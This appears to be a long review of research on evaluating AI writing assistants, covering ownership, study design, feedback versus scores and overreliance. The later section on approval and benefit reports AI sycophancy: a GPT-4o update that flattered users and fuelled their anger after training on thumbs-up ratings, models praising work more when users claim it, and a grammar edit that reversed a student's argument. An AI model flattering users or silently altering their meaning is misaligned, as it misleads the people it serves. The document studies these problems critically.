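Ownership shows more clearly than any other part of user experience why a better text may not mean a better assistant. In *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026), 253 people wrote short essays with AI help at different stages or none at all. Any help reduced their sense of ownership, with planning help reducing it only slightly and drafting help reducing it most. The more text and ideas the AI contributed, the less people felt that the essay was theirs, but the better the essay was.

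A team would therefore favour more AI drafting if it measured only essay quality, but would restrict the AI to planning if it measured only ownership. Asking writers for an outline first does not remove this conflict, because the AI still contributed significantly more ideas when it drafted an essay from the participant's own outline than when it helped with planning.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that two kinds of AI help lowered writers' sense of ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points on the study's scale. Adapting the suggestions to the writer's style raised it by 0.43 points, so some of the loss may be recoverable.

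Whether the writer or the AI drafts first also seems to affect the writer's sense of ownership. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for people who offer mental health support online, one participant felt most secure about ownership when they wrote a reply first and had the AI strengthen it. Two others felt that they were cleaning up the system's text, and one of them wished the roles had been reversed. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people felt more ownership when the AI edited than when it wrote, and when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand.

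If the amount of help matters, limiting it might protect writers' sense of ownership. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test of this idea, in which 24 students wrote short essays in three groups of eight. One group had no AI, one could send three prompts and got answers of at most 100 words, and one had unlimited access.

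| Measure | No AI | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade (%) | 88.7 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Writing time (minutes) | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Unsure | – | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Would not submit it | – | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Grades were almost identical, so a teacher who saw only the essays would have had no reason to prefer either arrangement. The difference in ownership (62.5% against 25%) amounts to three students. If the type of access made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about 31% of such experiments. The groups also differed in the kind of help they received as well as the amount, because the researchers had instructed the limited assistant to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas. A student who is unsure about submitting an essay may also be worried about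 the rules on AI, regardless of how they feel about the text.

The results can therefore depend on which question researchers ask. In an experiment with postcards, also cited in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, people felt little ownership of messages that an AI had written for them, yet did not name the AI as the author. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman (2025) note that researchers have no compact, comparable measure of ownership in creative work. Existing questionnaires either cover creativity without ownership or treat ownership too broadly. Until there is a shared measure, a one-point drop in ownership may not mean the same thing in different studies.

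Ownership also matters more for some texts than for others. According to *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), people who write mainly to convey information see the ideas and planning as their own contribution, while those who care about style and voice want more control over the wording. Someone filling in a complaint form may not care about owning either the ideas or the wording. High ownership isn't always a good sign. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT for planning or reviewing felt more ownership than those who used it for everything, but warns that they might feel that ownership without having learned anything.

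### Cost, size and repeatability

Developers who prefer automatic scores can object that user studies are expensive, too small to trust and hard to repeat. The review in *SPHERE* largely supports this objection. Ma, Zhao and colleagues examined 39 papers, published between 2022 and 2024, that introduced systems for people to use with a language model. Only five papers had more than 30 participants, and only two studied the system in everyday use. Of the 25 papers that numerically measured how well a system worked in practice, eight relied entirely on users' ratings.

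The cost of a study depends heavily on what participants have to do. Zhou and colleagues paid 231 of their participants $12 an hour for about 19 minutes each, less than $900 in total. The total was low partly because nobody had to write anything. The 14 students in the CoWriter experiment each spent up to three hours practising and writing, or up to 42 hours altogether. Researchers also have to build a working system and read what people wrote, which can easily cost more than paying the participants.

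As for size, the number of people needed depends on the design. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two assistants, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 × (s/d)²

if each person tries one assistant, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. If everyone tries both, they need about

people in total = 8 × (s′/d)²

where s′ is the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two ratings. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 point, which is realistic for a five-point scale, and half a point is the smallest difference worth knowing about. Separate groups then require 128 people, but 32 are enough if everyone tries both assistants. With 14, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a point.

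A small study can be adequate if it compares the same people under both conditions and tests for a large effect. It also has to vary the order of the conditions, as Amar and colleagues did, because people may be more practised or more tired the second time. Eight students per group is too few for almost any comparison between groups.

*SPHERE* mainly addresses repeatability. Its evaluation card is a short form with five questions that researchers can use to plan a study and then publish with the results. For the CoWriter experiment, a card might read:

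| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is being evaluated? | The whole system, especially engagement, ownership and the finished post |
| How? | Writing tasks with both systems, questionnaires, logs and outside readers |
| Who takes part? | 14 graduate students with experience of academic writing |
| When, and for how long? | Two sessions of up to 75 minutes, within 48 hours of each other |
| How do the researchers check the evaluation? | They vary the order of the systems and the topics |

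A card like this makes gaps easy to spot. This one shows that nobody used CoWriter for as long as a week, so the students' engagement may partly reflect its novelty.

To test the card, Ma, Zhao and colleagues asked two doctoral students to plan how they would repeat a published evaluation, first using only the paper, then using both the paper and a card. The second plans were more detailed and accurate. One student had overlooked two of the three parts of the evaluation and added them after seeing the card. But a second attempt is likely to be better anyway, and neither student repeated the evaluation.

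A card also cannot restore access to a model that its developer has withdrawn. Published logs help because other researchers can try new measures on old sessions without recruiting anyone, as Fang and colleagues did with the CoAuthor logs. Lee and colleagues also released their logs. Logs cannot show how people would respond to a newer assistant, so evaluating each new system still requires some new users.

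## The feedback that a number leaves out

A developer can learn from a satisfaction rating of 3 out of 5 that writers dislike an assistant's drafts, but still has to find out what to change. Ma and colleagues ask what their ROUGE score of 50.5 indicates and where the text needs improvement. Someone with experience can answer the first question from the score but not the second, because texts with different faults can have the same score.

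### A complaint about a kettle

An invented example shows what else a writer might want to know. Dana Reed is complaining to a shop about a faulty kettle, and gives her writing assistant these notes: order 4471, delivered 3 March, stopped heating 17 March, wants her money back, no reply to her first email. The assistant drafts this:

> Dear Sir or Madam,
>
> I am deeply disappointed with the kettle I recently bought from you. It stopped working after a short time, which has caused me considerable inconvenience. Please look into this matter and send me a replacement at your earliest convenience.
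>
> Yours faithfully,
> Dana Reed

A scoring program gives the email 62 out of 100. Dana might guess that it could be better, but she can't tell whether to rewrite it, correct one phrase or send it as it is. Nine kinds of feedback would help her or the assistant's developer:

| Kind of feedback | What it covers | For Dana's email | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The words that need attention | "the kettle I recently bought from you" | Writer |
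| Type of problem | The category the fault belongs to | Missing information | Developer |
| Reason | Why it is a fault | Staff can't find the purchase without an order number | Both |
| Suggested change | Wording or an action that would fix it | Add "(order 4471)" after "kettle" | Writer |
| Seriousness | The harm if nobody fixes it | High, because the shop can't act on the email | Both |
| Work remaining | The time and effort until the text is usable | Three small changes, about two minutes | Both |
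| Fit to reader and purpose | Whether the text suits its reader and is likely to achieve its aim | Staff won't know that this is her second email | Writer |
| Change to meaning or voice | Where the draft departs from what the writer meant or how they write | Dana wants a refund, not a replacement | Writer |
| Certainty | How likely the feedback is to be right | Almost certain about the order number, unsure whether "deeply disappointed" is too strong | Both |

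Dana has one email to fix, so she needs to know which words to change and what to write instead. A developer is more interested in how often drafts leave out details from the writer's notes. To measure that, the developer needs each fault labelled so that a program can count the labels, much as Ma and colleagues counted edits by category. Knowing how serious each fault is helps Dana decide whether to send the email now and helps the developer decide which fault to work on first.

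An assistant that sees only the draft could notice that the order number is missing. It would need Dana's notes to learn that she wants a refund, and some of her earlier emails to judge whether the draft sounds like her.

Fan, Davis and Viberg (2026), in *From Intention to Text*, describe a prototype that collects some of this information. Users talk through their plans with a voice assistant, which turns those plans into a list of goals and later checks the text against each one. Twelve people with expertise in human–computer interaction tried it, and four reported that it helped them find missing content or make revisions that fitted their goals. A researcher controlled the assistant's responses behind the scenes, and Fan and colleagues did not evaluate the finished texts, so it is unclear whether the feedback improved anyone's writing. In their survey of 17 students, setting goals and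 coping with changes to them were the most stressful of ten writing challenges, which is a good reason to let users change their goals.

### Two drafts that score 62

Suppose the reference text for a very short complaint is "Please refund my kettle, order 4471, which stopped working", which has nine words. The two drafts below, also invented, get the same ROUGE-1 score:

| Draft | Precision | Recall | F1 × 100 |
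|---|---|---|---|
| Please refund my kettle. | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 62 |
| Please refund my kettle, order 4471, which stopped working, like everything else your dreadful, greedy shop has ever sold me. | 9/20 = 0.45 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 62 |

The short draft needs an order number and a description of the fault. The long draft has both, but its last eleven words should be deleted. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell which draft to lengthen and which to shorten.

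Seeing precision and recall separately would help the developer, since low recall suggests that the draft is missing something and low precision suggests that it contains something extra. But eleven words of polite thanks would produce the same figures as the eleven words of insult, so the developer would still have to read the draft to know what was added.

### Grades and comments at school

The best-known experiment on numbers and comments is older than any of these scores. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) randomly assigned twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Israel to receive a one-sentence comment, a grade, or both. The pupils made words from a set of letters and thought of uses for objects, and they received feedback after each of the first two sessions. The comments named something the pupil had done well and one thing to try, such as finding more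 long words.

Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. The table shows their average scores on the word puzzle before any feedback and in the third session, when they expected no more feedback.

| Feedback | High achievers: before | High achievers: third session | Low achievers: before | Low achievers: third session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
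| Comment only | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grade only | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Grade and comment | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Scores rose by roughly 30% among pupils who received only comments and fell by about 40% among those who also received a grade. The grade seems to have drawn attention away from the comment. When Butler asked pupils to recall their feedback, 95% of those given only a comment remembered at least part of it, compared with 45% of those also given a grade. Pupils with a grade were also less likely to act on the advice. Among pupils whose comment suggested finding more short words, 87% of those given only the comment did so, compared with 31% of those also given a grade.

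If adults react the same way, an assistant that displays a large "62" above its comments could make them less useful. There are several reasons for caution. The tasks were puzzles, not essays or emails. Butler assigned whole classes, four to each kind of feedback, but analysed the results as if she had assigned pupils individually, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The grades also ranked pupils against their classmates, on a bell curve from 40 to 99. Guskey, in a commentary for Education Week (2019), complains that people often cite such studies without paying attention to details like this. A score that compares Dana's email with a fixed standard might distract her less than one that compares her with other customers.

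Later research supports comments over grades. *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier studies in primary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved less and were less motivated than those who received comments. They achieved more than pupils who received no feedback, but were less motivated.

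The evidence is mixed on whether adding a grade makes a comment less useful. Butler's pupils did worse on the word puzzle with a grade and a comment than with a grade alone. But Kappan, an education magazine, describes a 1958 experiment by Page in which students who received a grade with a standard comment later scored higher than those who received only a grade, and students who received individual comments did better still. Ohio State University reports a study by Koenka in which grades with written comments on a high-stakes test motivated students more than no feedback did. A product that already shows a score is therefore probably better with comments than without them, but removing the score might improve it further.

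### What writers learn from comments

*Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026) tested how well writers can judge the quality of their text from comments alone, which a defender of scores might consider too vague. In the online experiment, 847 people in the UK wrote short essays about a picture, and about ten evaluators graded each essay from 1 to 5. Most writers then received written comments from one evaluator, who was not allowed to mention the grade. The writers estimated their average grade before and after reading the comments.

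After reading an evaluator's comments, writers moved their first estimates toward that evaluator's hidden grade, by about 0.45 points for each point of difference. A change of less than a full point makes sense because the comments came from only one of the ten evaluators. The evaluators were kinder when they knew the writer would read their comments. Their feedback on essays they had graded 2 was about as positive as their private comments on essays graded 3, but writers seemed to allow for this. Writers can therefore roughly infer the grade from a comment, but a grade alone wouldn't let anyone work out what the evaluator had said.

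In one version of the experiment, 188 writers could revise their essays. Benoît and colleagues report that essays improved more after more concrete advice. Evaluators decided how concrete to be, so part of the difference may come from which essays they chose to write more about.

Comments that impress a rater don't always lead to better revisions, as *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) found in an experiment with 70 graduate students. The students revised an argumentative essay after feedback from a teacher or from an AI given one of two prompts. Raters gave the highest marks to the feedback from the prompt that made the AI reason step by step, but the students who received it did not improve significantly more than those who received a teacher's feedback.

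With about 23 students in each group, however, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a larger trial in an economics course, where 354 students received feedback on two essays, once from teaching assistants working with an AI tool and once from teaching assistants alone. Revisions were better after the AI-assisted feedback. The difference was roughly half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile, and the smaller experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

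### Comments written by language models

Language models can produce a score and a comment together, and the two don't always correspond closely. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students writing in English as a second language. Human experts had already scored the reviews from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, including structure, citation and grammar, and commented where they wished. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken.

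In 59% to 88% of cases, each model's score was within one point of the score given by the human it agreed with most. Most scores were close to the average, which makes such agreement easier to reach. Lower scores tended to come with more problems listed in the comment, but the correlation ranged from only −0.23 to −0.56 across the models and prompts. Two reviews with the same score for structure could therefore list quite different numbers of problems.

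The models' comments depended heavily on the prompt. The models named just over two problems per criterion when the researchers asked about all nine criteria at once, and six to eight when each criterion had its own prompt. With separate prompts, they were also more likely to point to a particular part of the text and offer a correction. Two of the three main human assessors averaged 1.3 problems per comment. The third averaged 3.8, but commented on only a quarter of the criteria.

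Wang and colleagues judged the comments with another language-model program, which extracted each problem and checked whether the comment located it, suggested a change and supplied a correction. The program did not assess how serious each problem was or whether a correction would alter the writer's meaning. No student revised a review using the models' comments, so the study shows that the comments were specific but not whether they helped.

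Some teachers would prefer an assistant to leave out corrections altogether. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten tutors from university writing centres for *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*. One tutor never offers a student more than four words in a row, because students tend to adopt any complete sentence they hear. The researchers then built Writor, an assistant that asks for the writer's goals and responds with praise, questions, examples and a reader's reactions, but tries not to supply text the writer could paste in.

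Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave its feedback 3.84 for the balance of praise and criticism but only 3.00 for overall helpfulness. Specificity received the lowest of the six quality ratings. Some reviewers found the comments too general and others too specific, and one tutor made both complaints. Most reviewers thought Writor was better than other generative AI tools but not as good as an instructor or a writing centre.

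These ratings are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues did not have the reviewers try another tool for comparison. Also, twenty-two of the thirty tested Writor on a sample essay or cover letter, so they could not judge whether its comments fit their own intentions. Still, the results suggest that no single level of detail suits everyone. A student may learn more from a question about a missing detail, but Dana, who only wants her money back, would rather have the corrected sentence.

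### Too many comments

A list of every problem can be as hard to use as a score. If GPT-4o's feedback lists about six problems for each of nine criteria, a student receives about 55 in total, compared with about 74 from Gemini. The literature reviews averaged 930 words without references, so the student would receive one problem for every 13 to 17 words. Some of the problems probably overlap, but the student would have to read the whole list to find out.

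Liu and colleagues limited Writor's initial feedback to five suggestions and three items of praise to avoid overwhelming writers. A limit like this makes it much more important to choose faults by how serious they are. If the assistant picked five faults at random from Dana's email, it might give her advice about "at your earliest convenience" and fail to mention that she never asked for a replacement. Grouping similar faults also helps, since one comment can deal with the same fault in several places.

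### Wrong but convincing

Explanations have a risk that a bare score does not, because a plausible reason can persuade a writer to make a bad change. Even if only one comment in twenty is wrong, a list of 55 contains two or three bad ones. The writer is also unlikely to spot a mistake in advice about a rule they don't know.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) found indirect evidence that explanations can make people less careful. The researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an AI assistant. Beforehand, half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

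The researchers expected people who understood the assistant better to catch more of the mistakes. Instead, these participants' letters contained more errors per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In an exploratory analysis, they also accepted more of the flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They rated the assistant easier to use, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

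Differences in native language could also explain the results. Only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted flawed suggestions, but they don't report the same check for errors in the finished letters. The video also explained the system in general rather than the reasons for particular suggestions, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a wrong reason given for a specific change.

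It does suggest that explaining in general how an assistant works does not replace marking the suggestions that need checking. For Dana, the assistant could flag the tone as uncertain, or link "a short time" in the email to the two dates in her notes. Rismani and colleagues recommend features that show the quality of suggestions, but did not test any.

Having an expert check the comments first may help, if the expert really checks them. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 pieces of AI feedback that 117 teachers could edit before students saw them. The teachers left about 80% unchanged, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether most of the feedback was good or the teachers were in a hurry.

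### When a number helps

A number is most useful to someone who has to compare texts but not revise them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single overall score makes it easier to compare a new model with established ones. A writer choosing between two finished versions of a letter may also find a score useful if it measures something they care about.

Numbers also show change over time. No More Marking, a company that assesses pupils' writing for schools, reports in *Is AI feedback true but useless?* that one group of pupils improved by an average of 8 points between two assessments, but only 64% of them scored higher the second time. A head teacher could hardly have learned this from hundreds of individual comments.

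Along with the score, the company gives schools a written comment and a personalised set of multiple-choice questions for each pupil, and an examiner's report for the teacher. It worries that the comments may be true but useless, because a pupil who knew how to be "more systematic" would have been so the first time. The company expects the questions to help more, but has not yet tested this.

Grammarly, a widely used writing assistant, has a correctness score that is easier to trace back to the text. Rismani and colleagues describe it as a count of the corrections Grammarly suggests for grammar, spelling and punctuation. A writer can go through those corrections one at a time and watch the count fall. Writor has a similar feature, a progress bar that shows how much of the feedback the writer has dealt with.

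A count like this covers only the faults the program looks for. In the cover-letter experiment, the group that had seen the longer video wrote letters that needed more corrections per word, but the researchers who rated the letters found no significant difference in relevance, flow or tone. Dana's email has no grammar, spelling or punctuation mistakes, so its count should be zero, even though it would get her another kettle instead of a refund.

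## When users' approval and their benefit come apart

Dana might still give her draft a thumbs-up, because it is polite and saved her the trouble of writing it. The most serious objection to judging assistants by what users think of them is that people can like help that does them no good and dislike help that benefits them. A developer who rewards an assistant for being liked may make it better at pleasing users without making it more useful to them.

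Researchers have four different things in mind when they talk about what users want or value:

| Measure | In Dana's case | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | She gives the draft a thumbs-up | She hasn't noticed the word "replacement" |
| Stated preference | She says she wants help most when she is in a hurry | People may not know what drives their choices |
| Observed choice | She accepts the draft and sends it | Accepting a draft is easier than checking it |
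| Result | The shop sends another kettle | It also depends on the shop, and takes longest to observe |

### Accurate feedback and pleasant feedback

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when honest criticism would be more useful. They used standing instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini three personalities. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was supportive and raised concerns gently, and one agreed with the user even against its own knowledge. They also tested the model without these instructions.

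The table combines two automatic tests with an experiment in which 198 people revised emails. In the accuracy test, the model answered factual questions and then faced repeated challenges from a user who supported a wrong answer. The feedback column shows how often the model's comments on a piece of work became more positive when the user claimed to have written it. The column leaves out ties, so 50% would mean the claim made no difference.

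| Personality | Accuracy under pressure (%) | More positive about user's own work (%) | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) | Words added to email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9 | 64.4 | 0.337 | 14.7 |
| Default | 59.6 | 79.5 | 0.285 | 8.9 |
| Supportive | 44.7 | 81.1 | 0.316 | 6.7 |
| Flattering | 8.7 | 80.8 | 0.239 | 8.8 |

The ratings came from a separate experiment, in which 200 people discussed policy questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the default. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. The two sycophantic personalities did no better than the default on any of these ratings.

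These results don't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions were matters of opinion and nobody rated the assistant on the factual questions. The accuracy-first assistant also had instructions to "skip unnecessary praise and filler", so some participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

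The email experiment measured the quality of participants' emails but not their approval. Participants wrote to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got feedback from an assistant at least twice and made the changes themselves. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then graded the drafts on the scale of an English-language test, without being told which assistant had helped or whether a draft was the first or the last.

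Emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and final scores did not differ detectably between personalities. But the 95% interval for the accuracy-first assistant's advantage over the default runs from −0.13 to 0.18 points. An advantage of 0.18 would be more than half the average improvement, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Nearly two-thirds of participants described their English as advanced, which left little room for feedback to help.

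For a writing assistant, the most worrying figures concern feedback on a user's own work. When users said they really liked a piece, the default model's comments became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons. The exact figure may not apply to emails, because the work included arguments, poems and mathematics, and GPT-4o judged the comments. Still, a writer who tells an assistant "I'm really pleased with this" is probably inviting less honest criticism without meaning to, and may well rate the kinder comments higher.

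### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users liked the updated model, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This happened partly because of how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

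Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The case is good evidence against relying on approval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says newer data and changes to memory may also have contributed. User feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days of the release.

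OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI commits there to giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but it should be a better guide to benefit because users will have seen some of the results by then. Dana, for example, would probably rate her draft differently after the second kettle arrived.

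### Ratings depend on expectations

Approval also depends on what people expected before they started. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. A web page introduced the model correctly to a third of them, as a better model to another third, and as a worse one to the rest. Participants then used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

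Before the tasks, people who believed they had a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who believed they had a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and how the model was described had no detectable effect.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at why users' impressions changed during the session. On two questionnaires, the change barely correlated with the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11) but clearly correlated with whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50). Some of that contrast is unsurprising, since asking whether a model exceeded your expectations is close to asking whether you now think better of it. The quality grades, which GPT-5 assigned, were also noisy. Their correlation with human ratings was only 0.30, about the same as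 between two human raters, so a weak link between quality and impressions would have been hard to detect.

The description had the least effect on the job message, the task most relevant to a writing assistant. The groups hardly differed there in whether they said the model had met their expectations, but they differed clearly for the funny phrases. The funny phrases were the most open-ended task, but they also always came last, so the effect may have grown with time. A company comparing two assistants can avoid most of the problem by hiding which is which. If that isn't possible, it can ask users beforehand what they expect and adjust for their answers.

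### Urgent emails and difficult emails

An assistant that offers help unprompted has to predict when the writer would welcome it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether asking people is a good way to find out. They wrote 16 scenarios about emails to a project manager, covering every combination of four factors: whether the reply was urgent, whether it took much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and from each pair chose the one where they would rather have an AI draft.

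From these choices, the researchers estimated a strength π for each scenario, using the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing scenario i over scenario j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A scenario with a strength of 0.6 should therefore beat one with a strength of 0.2 three times out of four. Strength was higher for emails that took more effort to write (rank correlation 0.597), but it was unrelated to urgency. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

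To see how much this matters for design, Lai and colleagues predicted the choices with three sets of weights:

| Source of the weights | Urgency (%) | Effort (%) | Sender (%) | Type of request (%) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 58.9 |
| Participants' rankings | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 57.7 |
| Participants' choices | 0 | 55 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 61.3 |

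The choice-based weights did better than the ranking-based weights by 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of 750 choices. The comparison favoured the choice-based weights, because the researchers had derived them from those choices.

Lai and colleagues call the result a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so participants considered them almost equally important. The weights of 40% and 30% reflect the order of the ranks but exaggerate the gap. Subtracting each average rank from 5 and dividing the weight in proportion would give urgency 29% and effort 28%. People do seem to have overrated urgency, but they knew that effort mattered.

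Averaging may also hide an effect of urgency. Participants were keener on help with urgent routine emails (an average strength of 0.48) than with urgent unusual ones (0.24). The difference could be due to chance, but urgency does affect the decision for someone who wants a quick draft of a routine reply and prefers to handle an urgent surprise alone.

Urgency came up in about 20% of the reasons people gave immediately after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end. Much of the gap probably reflects the number of themes people mentioned, which averaged about one in the immediate reasons and 2.8 in the reflections. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose from about 20% to 24%, so the gap is weak evidence that people misremembered their reasons.

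The study compares what people say with what they choose. Because the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody received a draft, neither measure shows whether a draft would have helped them.

### Accepting flawed suggestions

Real choices can also be poor evidence of benefit. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for revising it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students were randomly assigned either to only accept or reject each suggestion (65 students) or to also write a reason for each decision (64 students).

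| Suggestions accepted | No reason required (%) | Reason required (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81 | 86 |
| Flawed | 65 | 41 |
| All eight | 73 | 64 |

This is overreliance in the usual sense of accepting a model's output even when it is wrong. A product team that compared only overall acceptance rates would have preferred the version without reasons (73% versus 64%), even though users of that version accepted one more flawed suggestion each, on average.

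Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was 297 seconds when reasons were required and 121 seconds when they weren't. Many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding". Tao and colleagues deliberately made half the suggestions flawed, and the extra time would be harder to justify with an assistant that was rarely wrong. They also assessed the students' decisions but not their revised proposals, so the effect on the finished text is unknown.

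A suggestion can influence a text even if the writer doesn't accept it verbatim. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write two responses to a short story, one of them with an AI suggestion on the screen. The suggestion was a complete answer for an analytical question and an outline for a creative task. The researchers measured how closely each response resembled the suggestion. They made the same comparison for people who had not seen it, because any two texts about the same story will share some words.

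In the analytical task, 12.8% of the distinct words in the response and the suggested answer combined appeared in both if the writer had seen the suggestion, compared with 10.4% if not. The match in positive or negative tone roughly doubled, from 0.070 to 0.147. In the creative task, only the match in tone clearly increased. Across both tasks, 37 people said they had used the suggestion, of whom 22 mentioned that it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording. Some may not have realised how much wording they had picked up, although the average effect on wording was small.

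Welzel and Vincent found no reliable saving in time or workload. They note that they measured adoption rather than harmful overreliance, because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy. In their view, adoption becomes a concern when writers don't know how much the AI has shaped their text, when the task is meant to exercise their own reasoning, or when the text misrepresents their views.

### Changes in meaning

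Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found signs that AI help can misrepresent a writer's views. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which 27 used heavily. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but were about as satisfied with them. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

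The last figure doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's argument, because participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The 28 light users' essays were much like those of the people without AI, which fits either explanation.

A second analysis avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise the drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, which the students had also revised themselves. The models' revisions moved further from the drafts than the students' revisions did, and in a more uniform direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. The researchers measured this movement with vectors similar to those used in BERTScore. These vectors also respond to style, so not all of the movement is a change in meaning.

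One of their examples is clear, though. A student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that America was therefore perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The revision reverses the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion, but it reads smoothly enough that a hurried writer could easily approve it.

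### A trial that measured acceptance

In the abstract-editing experiment by Hazra and colleagues, writers aimed to get abstracts accepted by reviewers for an imaginary conference. Each writer edited three abstracts, and three reviewers judged each one. The writer earned a $15 bonus, equal to the basic payment, if at least two reviewers accepted an abstract chosen at random from the writer's three.

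Although reviewers were about as likely to accept AI drafts as human ones, acceptance was significantly correlated with the amount of editing. When writers knew that a draft came from AI, careful changes to its style were associated with a higher chance of acceptance. The edits may not have caused this, since careful people may both edit more and write better. Still, the finding is a reason for developers not to count every edit against an assistant, since writers can also make fewer edits by lowering their standards.

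The trial is a limited test of AI assistance. Every writer started from a finished abstract, so the trial compares editing an AI draft with editing a human one, not with writing from scratch. The reviewers also had the published abstract beside them and judged whether the edited version did the research justice, whereas a real conference would judge the paper as well.

### Similarity scores have the same problem

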